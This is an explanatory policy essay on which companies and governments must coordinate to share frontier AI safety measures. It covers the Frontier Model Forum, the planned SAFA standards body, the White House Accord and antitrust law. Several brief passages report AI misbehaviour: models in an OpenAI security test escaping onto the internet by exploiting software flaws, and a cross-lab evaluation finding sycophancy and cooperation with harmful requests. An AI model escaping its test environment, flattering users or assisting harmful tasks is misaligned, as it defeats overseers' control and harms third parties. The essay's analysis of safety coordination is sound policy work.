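# Which actors must coordinate to share frontier AI safety measures, and how membership fits the problem

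## What safety measures are shared, by whom, and what it means for membership to fit

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments and researchers who monitor them, have begun to share what they learn about keeping those systems safe. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A safety measure is anything that reduces the likelihood or severity of harm from an AI system, such as a safeguard, a test or a limit on the pace of development. These actors share or agree on safety measures through company forums, networks of government agencies and, in some proposals, treaty bodies. Each group has a membership rule that sets who may join, who must join and whom the other members can remove. This rule determines who receives the group's warnings and who must follow its standards.

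Suppose staff at one developer discover a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model gives answers its safeguards should block. It probably works on rival developers' models too, because they are trained on similar data with similar methods. If the staff fix their own model and tell no one, people with bad intent can switch to a competitor's model, and the public is hardly safer. The staff could instead tell the other leading developers, or tell a government, which may know of other models at risk but may also open an inquiry. They could also publish the jailbreak, which would reach every developer as well as everyone who wants to use it.

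Someone outside the companies who finds a jailbreak often has less choice about whom to tell. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has tried to report jailbreaks himself, writes that many vendors have no official channel for reports. Those that do almost always require a non-disclosure agreement that can stop the finder indefinitely from telling governments or other developers. Each developer also grades severity by its own rubric, so a flaw rated most severe at one company may be rated very low at another. This is one practitioner's account, but where such an agreement applies, the finder is barred from warning rival developers and the company has no duty to warn them.

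### Six kinds of measure

A jailbreak warning is only one of the things that developers and governments can share. The rest differ from it in who produces them, who can use them and how much harm a leak would do. They sort into six kinds:

- research methods, meaning techniques for making a model safe or checking that it is, such as monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers;
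- warnings of weaknesses and threats, such as a jailbreak or signs that someone is trying to steal a model;
- test results, meaning what a developer or an outside tester found on trying a particular model, for instance how far it helps with a biological weapon;
- incident reports, which record harm or a serious failure that has already happened;
- common standards, meaning shared definitions, test procedures and security practices;
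- agreed limits on pace, under which developers hold back from training or releasing models past some point. A compute threshold, which brings a model into scope once its training has used more than a set number of calculations, is one way to draw that line.

Some items are a mix of two kinds. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists papers on thresholds for biological risk, reporting tiers for biological safety tests, and security practices for AI agents. Each is partly a method and partly a draft standard.

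The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI companies, has drawn the most careful distinctions on the information side of this list. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often run together. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions among developers, researchers and governments, and depends on trust. Incident reporting starts only when an event meets a defined threshold, and it goes one way, usually from a company to an authority and usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real time. The affected developer leads the response and brings in forensic consultants, outside lawyers or government agencies as needed.

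These distinctions affect who should belong to a sharing group. The Forum argues that if joining exposes a company to reporting duties, the company will share less and keep to itself the near-misses and odd signals that fall short of a reportable incident. By that reasoning, a regulator should receive incident reports but perhaps not take part when companies exchange early warnings. The Forum represents companies that would bear the reporting duties, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The effect it describes is still plausible, but a group could address it by legally protecting shared material instead of excluding the regulator.

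The Forum's own arrangement is a working channel with a narrow scope. Its member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and by the time of the brief six were taking part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about vulnerabilities, threats to the security of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but the brief gives no example that an outsider could check.

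### The actors

Frontier developers know their own models best and can change them. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the models. They can release a repaired version, but they cannot recall copies that others already hold. Cloud and chip firms supply the computing power to train and run models, which gives them a view of large projects and some ability to refuse them. Outside testers, including the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examine models they did not build.

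AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Several now have other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI. Unlike regulators, the institutes usually cannot order a company to report or to stop.

A failure can also affect platforms and other third parties that had no part in causing it. OpenAI (2026) describes a security evaluation in which its models got onto the internet by finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in Artifactory, another company's tool for storing software packages. The models then exploited Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the flaw afterwards. A warning shared only among AI developers would not have reached Hugging Face or the maker of Artifactory, neither of which was running the test.

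Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that no actor on this list has authority over all the others. For emergencies, he proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file in advance what they would do if a given event occurred. This would reveal gaps and conflicts between their plans before a crisis. The proposal is untried, but it would include many more participants than any company forum does.

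### Public goods and club goods

Whether an actor contributes to a shared measure depends partly on who benefits. A public good, in economics, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Clean air is the usual example, and a published safety method is close to one. Such goods tend to be undersupplied because each beneficiary would rather someone else provided them. Mengesha sees this pattern in preparedness for AI failures, where the benefits spread across society but the burden falls on whoever must slow development, narrow a product's uses or pay for standby capacity. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect safety research to be underfunded for the same reason.

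A club good also serves many users at once, but its members can keep others out. The idea comes from Buchanan (1965), who wanted a theory of all goods between the purely private, which suit one person or family, and the purely public. The usual example is a shared swimming pool. According to Essential Scholars (2023), an introductory series on economists, each extra member lowers everyone's share of the cost, so the best number of members depends on the size of the pool and vice versa, and Buchanan solved for both together.

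Unlike a swimming pool, which gets crowded, an AI safety warning is as useful to the tenth reader as to the first. But adding members increases the risk of leaks, because each new recipient of a jailbreak could leak it. A group therefore has a strong reason to cap its membership if it shares live vulnerabilities, but little reason if it shares published methods.

Members can often choose whether to share what they produce with everyone or only with each other. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international safety project should publish its safety findings for everyone but give states a reason to join by reserving commercially valuable by-products for members or licensing them cheaply to members.

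### How separate efforts add up

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when one success is enough for everyone.

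Take three developers whose efforts on some safety problem come to 6, 4 and 1, and write X for the protection that everyone receives:

- sum: X = 6 + 4 + 1 = 11
- weakest link: X = min(6, 4, 1) = 1
- best shot: X = max(6, 4, 1) = 6

Two more units of effort affect X differently under each rule. Under the sum rule, X rises to 13 whichever developer they go to. Under the weakest-link rule, X triples if they go to the developer at 1 but doesn't change if they go to the developer at 6. Under the best-shot rule, X rises to 8 if they go to the developer at 6 but doesn't change if they go to the developer at 1.

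Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), applied the three rules to relations between states. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, describes the membership each rule requires. One capable country can protect the whole world from an asteroid by building a system to deflect it. Slowing climate change requires combined cuts from most large emitters, but not from a country as small as Monaco. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, because the disease can spread again from the last place where it survives.

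The rules also change how much actors contribute voluntarily. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models this for computer security. Actor i places a value vᵢ on a system that works, and each unit of effort xᵢ has a cost cᵢ. If the system works with probability P(X), the actor's expected payoff is P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ. Each actor adds effort until the expected benefit of another unit equals its cost, which happens when vᵢ·P′(X) = cᵢ. Actors with more at stake and lower costs therefore keep adding effort for longer.

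Let 6, 4 and 1 now stand for the levels of protection at which the three developers would stop. Under the sum rule, the developer with the highest level supplies all 6 units, and the others supply nothing because 6 already exceeds the levels at which they would stop. The total is still too low, because that developer ignores what the others gain. Varian reaches the same answer for the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the least committed developer limits all three to 1, because effort above the lowest contribution adds no protection.

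Hirshleifer found that voluntary supply falls short least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot, even though the weakest-link result looks like the worst of the three. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for it. Both results can hold because the outcome depends on how alike the actors are. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on another's effort, so actors with equal stakes and costs match one another. Varian shows that they then reach the best outcome, however many there are. But if newcomers differ at random in their costs, each addition makes a weakest-link system less reliable or leaves it unchanged, while a system that depends on the sum of efforts tends to improve. A group facing a weakest-link problem should therefore focus on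 helping or pressuring the laggard. Anomaly, drawing on Barrett, similarly concludes that each nation has a reason to contribute to the stability of the others.

Real cases are rarely at either extreme. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to his paper, describes a range of mixtures in which one ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The result is the plain sum if every weight is one, and the weakest link if only the smallest contribution counts. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the three developers above would produce 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5. Cornes and Hartley (2007) call such situations "weaker-link", and the jailbreak is probably one of them, because an unrepaired model does damage in proportion to its capabilities. A flaw in a less capable model therefore matters less than the same flaw in a leading one.

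All these formulas count every actor who affects the outcome, whether or not that actor belongs to a group, so leaving the developer at 1 out of the meeting does not raise the minimum.

### What it means for membership to fit

The political scientist Oran Young called the mismatch between institutions and the things they manage the problem of fit. Young (2002), in *Matching institutions and ecosystems*, uses migratory animals as his plainest case. An agreement to protect salmon or geese cannot succeed unless it includes everyone with jurisdiction over the migration route, yet such agreements often leave out part of the range. His explanations include ignorance of the biology, special interests that can shape an agreement to suit themselves, and new technology that can make a working agreement inadequate. Folke, Pritchard and colleagues (2007), in *The Problem of Fit between Ecosystems and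 Institutions*, likewise treat fit as a matter of both time and space.

An older principle from public finance holds that those who bear the effects of a decision should take part in it. *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (Olson, 1969) addresses how to divide responsibilities among levels of government. As *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* describes Olson's rule, the area that benefits from a policy should coincide with the territory of the government that runs and pays for it. Otherwise, benefits or costs spill over onto people whom the deciding government has no reason to consider. *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Kaul et al., 2003) similarly recommends "matching circles of stakeholders and decisionmakers".

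Young's test identifies the actors who can make an arrangement fail, and Olson's identifies the people affected by the result. These groups overlap heavily for salmon but can differ greatly for AI, where a handful of developers decide how carefully to test a model and a hospital on another continent may suffer if they test it badly. The sense of fit that matters most for lowering risk is the degree to which a group's members are the actors whose conduct determines the risk the group exists to reduce. Whether the people who bear that risk should also be members is partly a question of fairness and partly a practical one, since they are often the first to notice that something has gone wrong. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which applies the narrower test to AI, shared evaluations, standards and incident reports work only to the extent that they cover the actors and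 activities relevant to the hazard.

A group can be too narrow to fit the problem. The Frontier Model Forum describes its six participating firms as the organisations at the frontier of AI development, but in the same brief it speaks of extending the scheme to "other frontier AI companies", so by its own account the six are not the whole frontier. The Forum had already announced a pilot with non-members, starting with those companies, in its *Progress Update* of February 2026. Until they join, a jailbreak that all six have repaired may still work on a seventh developer's model. The six repairs still help, because they leave an attacker fewer and perhaps weaker models to choose from.

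A group can also be too wide. If twenty developers receive a warning that concerns models at only three of them, the other seventeen cannot use it but could leak it. The Forum warns of low-value noise, which builds up when members share material without context or a clear recipient. A wide group can include members whose presence makes the others guarded, which is the Forum's worry about regulators. And a group may be too wide and too narrow at once, for example if it includes forty governments with no frontier developer in their countries but lacks one important developer.

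### The smallest membership for each kind of measure

Hirshleifer and Barrett were not writing about AI developers, so matching their rules to the six kinds of measure takes some inference. Several kinds have two stages. Finding a new safety method is a best-shot problem, since one laboratory's success is enough if it publishes. But each developer must then use the method, because one that ignores it stays as dangerous as before. Warnings divide in the same way between discovering a flaw and repairing it. Test results and incident reports are more like sums, because each adds to a common stock of evidence. Losing a few minor contributors does little harm, although a single missing report may prove important.

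Barrett covers standards and limits on pace separately from the three basic rules, in a chapter on coordination and global standards and another on mutual restraint. When a standard is meant to make two laboratories' test results comparable, every adopter gains from using the same one as the others, so it can start with a few willing adopters and grow. The summary of Barrett's Carnegie Council talk *Why Cooperate?* (2007) gives a similar example, in which countries gain from keeping time by a common system. A standard that sets a minimum level of safety is a weakest-link problem. Limits on pace are the hardest case, because the fastest developer sets the speed of the whole field and each developer that holds back increases the reward for another to go ahead.

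| Kind of measure | How efforts add up | Smallest membership in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Best shot for the discovery, weakest link for its use | One capable laboratory that publishes; for use, every developer whose models pose the risk |
| Warnings of weaknesses and threats | Best shot for finding the flaw, close to weakest link for repairing it | The finder and everyone who makes or runs an affected system, including third parties |
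| Test results | Roughly a sum | The model's developer, a competent tester and whoever decides on release |
| Incident reports | Roughly a sum | The developers and platforms that see most incidents, and one authority able to act |
| Common standards | Coordination if the aim is comparable results, weakest link if the aim is a minimum level of safety | A few large adopters for comparability; for a minimum, every developer able to cause the harm |
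| Agreed limits on pace | Weakest link in restraint | Every developer able to pass the limit, and the governments that can hold them to it |

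## The case for a body of the leading developers

The companies that build the most capable models are the easiest actors to bring together, because there are few of them and each can change its own models without anyone's permission. Some people therefore argue that these companies should organise themselves, with or without government supervision. The best-known advocates run such companies. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for coordination among developers that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, had worked out a legal design for private oversight in 2025.

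### Knowledge, shared threats and speed

A developer can see which requests got past its safeguards, which accounts sent them and how a model behaved in training. Outsiders learn little of this unless the developer tells them. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, made this argument to a US House subcommittee in June. He described the Frontier Model Forum, which he directs, as a trusted channel for getting knowledge of new capabilities and risks from the industry to officials and the public. His main example was recent models' ability to find unknown software flaws on their own, which he said should have surprised nobody. In 2024, an AI agent found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a common database. The next year, a Berkeley team using the leading models of the time found 15 unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20.

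Those results were all public, so they are at least as much a sign that officials overlooked published evidence as that they lacked a private channel. The argument is stronger for details that are unsafe to publish, such as the exact wording of a working jailbreak.

The developers also face the same attackers. Meserole cites groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that have used AI agents throughout their cyberattacks, from scouting a target to stealing its data. One attacker built malware that used general-purpose models to write harmful code as it ran. If one company closes an attacker's account, the attacker can open another with a competitor, which will catch them sooner if it knows their methods.

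Speed also favors a body of developers, because a company can act on a warning the same day, while a government may need a new law or at least an internal agreement. Meserole adds that building on trusted relationships is faster than setting up new institutions. But company groups can also be slow. The Frontier Model Forum received its mandate to share information in July 2023, and its members signed their agreement in March 2025, 20 months later. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent the last year of that period working with the firms' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The speed advantage therefore comes from using a channel that already exists.

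### Three proposals

Amodei proposes three steps in his essay. First, developers give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to their work. Second, the industry coordinates on the pace of progress. Third, countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all supported the call for a slowdown.

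The steps require very different groups to take part. One company can let evaluators in by itself, and the public gains something even if no rival follows. Coordinating on pace, the second step, works only if every company able to pull ahead takes part. Some of those companies may be in countries whose governments have no reason to defer to an American industry group, so this step probably depends on the third.

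Hassabis made a narrower proposal, that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before their developers release them. He expected industry to provide most of the money, since the organisation would have to attract first-rate engineers and pay for a lot of computing power. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he thought it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. For the second, he pointed to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

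Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a legal incentive for developers to join a certification scheme. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Joining would be optional, but certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Certification is therefore a club good, because developers outside the scheme would remain exposed to those lawsuits.

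The protection means that people who are harmed lose a possible claim against the developer. Certifying bodies might also compete for developers' business by being lenient. Ball relies on government oversight to guard against this, so his design still needs officials who know enough to recognise a lax certifier, though they would not have to test every model themselves.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

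The Forum is the only company group of this kind with a track record. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying. Meserole says it has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and testing.

The founders' launch announcement required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The first condition limits the group to companies with relevant knowledge. The second lets the Forum refuse a careless company. This makes sense when members exchange jailbreaks that still work, but it may exclude the company whose models most need repair.

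The three categories in the March 2025 agreement cover much more than jailbreaks. Vulnerabilities also include data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. Reports of threats can name the likely attackers, their route of attack and the technical traces they leave. The capabilities of concern include a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to help with cyberattacks, and to act on its own.

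The agreement developed from an informal practice. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other firms to hear about them. The formal channel can also carry material that no member would publish. Each member still decides what to report, and reports go only to other member firms, so governments and outside companies such as Hugging Face do not receive them automatically.

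Other channels could fill some of that gap. Many developers have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with CAISI. Banks, utilities and other industries have long exchanged cyber warnings through their own information-sharing centres, and Meserole presents the Forum's channel as a complement to these. A warning could pass from the Forum through one of these centres to a hospital or a water company, if someone is responsible for passing it on and the Forum's limits on use allow it.

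In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared material in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the channel to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. Some tools were too sensitive to publish, but the Forum planned to share them more widely.

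The update contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six firms contribute or one or two supply most of the material. It would be more informative if it included how many reports each firm sent, how many firms found that a reported flaw affected their own models, and how long repairs took. The Forum could publish these totals without revealing any flaw.

### Sharing information about copied models

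By April 2026, the Forum's members were also sharing information about a threat to their businesses, the copying of their models through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. Companies often do this legitimately, for example to make a cheaper version of their own model. Meserole calls it adversarial distillation when someone does it on an industrial scale and against the provider's terms of service.

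On safety, Meserole argues that the second model acquires abilities without their safeguards. If its maker releases it openly, anyone can use those abilities without a provider watching for misuse. He told the subcommittee that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with adversarial distillation. That may overstate the case, because operators can strengthen their systems whichever model an attacker uses.

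The example still shows why a company group may work well on some threats. Each member loses money when someone copies its model, so each has a reason to report signs of copying and act on others' reports. The same incentive makes the group a less neutral judge of the danger. A member might report a rival for copying when the main harm is to its own sales, and a firm outside the Forum would have little chance to answer. Meserole himself said that clearer legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

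### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Cooperation between developers can start with two companies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards around its models so that the other could complete its tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

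Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated users who wanted help with clearly harmful tasks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI models declined less often and made more errors.

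The companies learned things they might not have found alone, because each used tests that the other had not designed its models to pass. Publishing the results also gave outsiders something to check. But the tests were artificial, and each company knew its own models far better than its rival's, so comparisons between the models are rough. The exercise covered models already on the market, so it could not inform the decision to release them. It also depended on goodwill between competitors. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, citing a breach of its terms of service, though it said access for safety testing would continue.

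Two firms can exchange tests under a simple agreement, since each has something the other wants and can withdraw if the other stops. Six firms form 15 possible pairs, each with its own access arrangements and legal terms. A shared body that tests every member's models would replace those 15 agreements with six, one per firm. This is one practical argument for the organisation that OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning with Google.

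### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal. Ten days later the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

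Most of what is known about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays the fullest account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, set the qualifications for independent auditors, and write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also define what developers' voluntary safety promises require in practice, so that companies making the same promise would have to do the same things.

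The planners disagree on whether SAFA should test models itself. Some believe CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional evaluations. This would bring in more money and expertise, but the developers would be paying for the body that judges their products. The less ambitious option is to support outside testers, but it has a similar weakness if SAFA chooses or pays them.

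The plan originally included federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. The companies went ahead alone, although some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

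A consensus looks distant. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, so Meta is unlikely to join SAFA at the start. Reports name only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders, which also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, the other two members of the Frontier Model Forum. Elon Musk's xAI is not a founder either, even though Musk supported Amodei's essay.

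How much these absences matter depends on what SAFA does first. Three large developers are enough to start a common way of reporting test results, but if SAFA set a minimum level of safety, Meta and xAI could ignore it.

#### What SAFA would take from FINRA

FINRA is a private organisation, but public law makes its work possible. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would write rules for their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Membership was optional at first, but staying out was expensive because an association could forbid its members to offer outside brokers better terms than they gave the general public. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers.

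Almost every US broker that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, so a broker cannot escape a strict rule by resigning. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members, and an expelled firm can no longer carry on most of its business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can review its penalties, so FINRA cannot write whatever rules its largest members prefer.

SAFA as planned has neither feature, so it resembles FINRA mainly in its proposed functions. No law would make a developer join, and no agency would review SAFA's rules. Stan notes that the reports set out no enforcement powers. A developer that disliked a test result could leave and go on selling its models. Leaving might have consequences if large customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on SAFA's approval, much as the old limits on dealing with outsiders put pressure on brokers before 1983.

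The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator has reported that it is already running, but neither the companies nor a major news organisation appeared to have confirmed this by early December, so SAFA is best regarded as a plan.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration brought six companies together at the White House to sign voluntary commitments: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

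The commitments mostly concern how each company monitors itself, so saying that the companies police each other overstates them. A company that hires its own auditor and reports to a committee of its own board is not policing a competitor. The other companies might learn something if the auditors used the same methods and shared their findings, but that would require a further agreement.

Trump also created a government counterpart, a task force named the Super Intelligence Force, and in early October chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. This gives people who bear the risk a way to reach officials, but does not make them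 signatories.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates for the first milestones, which fall on two days. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
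| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will have auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. Starting early lets the auditors help shape the standards, but the six auditors may each begin with a different idea of what counts as adequate. The signatories appear to recognise this problem. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian newspaper report on the meeting, says they stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.

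If that report is right, the Forum has a new role. Nvidia and xAI were not among its six members in June, so it would have to admit them or work with them as outsiders, perhaps through its planned pilot with non-members. But the Forum's information-sharing agreement was designed for warnings, and auditing standards raise different questions about who should write them and who can object.

### What competition law allows

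When rivals meet to agree on anything, they risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefits.

Sharing technical warnings is fairly safe under antitrust law. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The information is usually technical, such as the signature of a piece of malware or the internet address behind an attack, and it helps companies protect their networks. It reveals very little about a company's prices, output or business plans.

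That reasoning applies well to jailbreaks. A firm that learns of one can fix its own model, but cannot work out the sender's future prices or release dates. The Forum's other categories of information need more care. A warning that a model still in training can help design a pathogen may be important for safety, but it also reveals to rivals how far the developer has got. The Forum says that its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with competition law. Its staff could reduce the risk further by removing commercial details before sending a warning to members.

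Agreements on pace are different, because release dates and the speed of development are among the main ways AI companies compete. If three developers agree that every model must pass a certain biological safety test before release, a developer that passes early can release early, so the three still compete to build a safe model quickly. If they agree instead that nobody will release a model before June, they stop competing on release date, however safe their models are. The 2014 statement does not protect the second agreement, because it deals with exchanging information and not with promises to hold back a product.

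Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and struck down the ban. A court would probably also reject the argument that AI developers may agree to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous.

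Informal government approval does not solve this either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies claimed that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials cannot excuse such a scheme without authority from Congress. A White House ceremony would therefore not protect the Accord's signatories if they later agreed release dates among themselves. Their commitments so far do not include such an agreement.

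Antitrust officials have given AI companies little reason to expect leniency. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In July 2024, she and Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, joined British and European regulators in warning that large firms could use AI partnerships to weaken competitors. That December, their agencies withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, voted against the withdrawal. None of these positions was about sharing safety warnings, but the withdrawal left companies with less guidance. In June 2026, Meserole was still asking Congress to clarify what security information companies may share.

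Developers that want to slow down have lawful options. Each can decide on its own, as Anthropic did when it gave evaluators access. They can jointly ask the government to impose a limit on everyone, because competition law protects genuine petitions to government. They can also describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. For an agreement on pace, the surest course is a law that permits it or a regulator that sets the limit itself. Both require government involvement, which the group was meant to make unnecessary.

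### Who writes the rules

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect.

Standards bodies in other industries give good reason to worry that members will use safety rules to shut out competitors. In the case that became *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used US safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel group had no immunity from competition law, even though many local governments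 later adopted the code. The steel makers had raised safety objections to plastic, and other members could not easily tell whether these were commercially motivated.

An AI standards body could shut out rivals more easily. A test that costs the same for every model is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a small company. If SAFA decides who qualifies as an auditor, it could approve too few, and newcomers might wait months for an appointment while the founders used auditors they already knew. A rule against open-weight models would damage companies whose business depends on them, whatever its safety merits. These are only possibilities, since SAFA has so far published no rules. Its three founders would benefit from some kinds of rule, but that does not show that they intend to write them.

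The founders do not appear to have answered Gomez directly, but their proposals offer a partial reply. Hassabis wants tests for the most powerful systems, which would exempt most smaller developers. He also asked for US backing, and the three companies first sought federal oversight, which a group trying to exclude its rivals might have avoided. But established companies can also gain from government rules that newcomers struggle to meet, and SAFA's current plan lacks the oversight that the founders could otherwise cite.

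Fair procedures would help more than assurances. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone and wire links to a nonmember securities dealer in Texas, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the Exchange, although Congress had given it the job of regulating its members. SAFA could meet the same concern by publishing its entry test, giving reasons when it refuses an applicant or fails a model, and letting someone other than a competitor hear appeals. It could also set fees by developer size and reserve board seats for smaller firms, open-weight developers and people with no stake in any AI company.

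Other critics fear that such a body would be too lenient with its members. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. The two worries are compatible, since a group of incumbents could set costly requirements that they already meet and avoid any that would delay their products. Independent directors and public appeals would reduce both dangers but slow decisions. SAFA could limit the delay by applying those safeguards to standards and admissions while leaving urgent warnings to a smaller, faster channel such as the Forum's.

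## The case for a coalition of like-minded governments

A government can make all rival companies follow a rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. People who want governments to lead on AI safety begin their argument with this power. Many would start with a few states that already trust one another, because such a group can agree sooner and exchange more sensitive material than a body open to everyone.

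### What governments can add

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a British government statement from December 2026, describes one use of this power. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, organisations that provide essential services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that cut corners would face larger fines. The bill also extends Britain's cyber security rules to data centres. It covers attacks, not AI developers' own models, but a law on dangerous model behaviour could work the same way, whereas the Frontier Model Forum cannot fine a member that withholds a warning.

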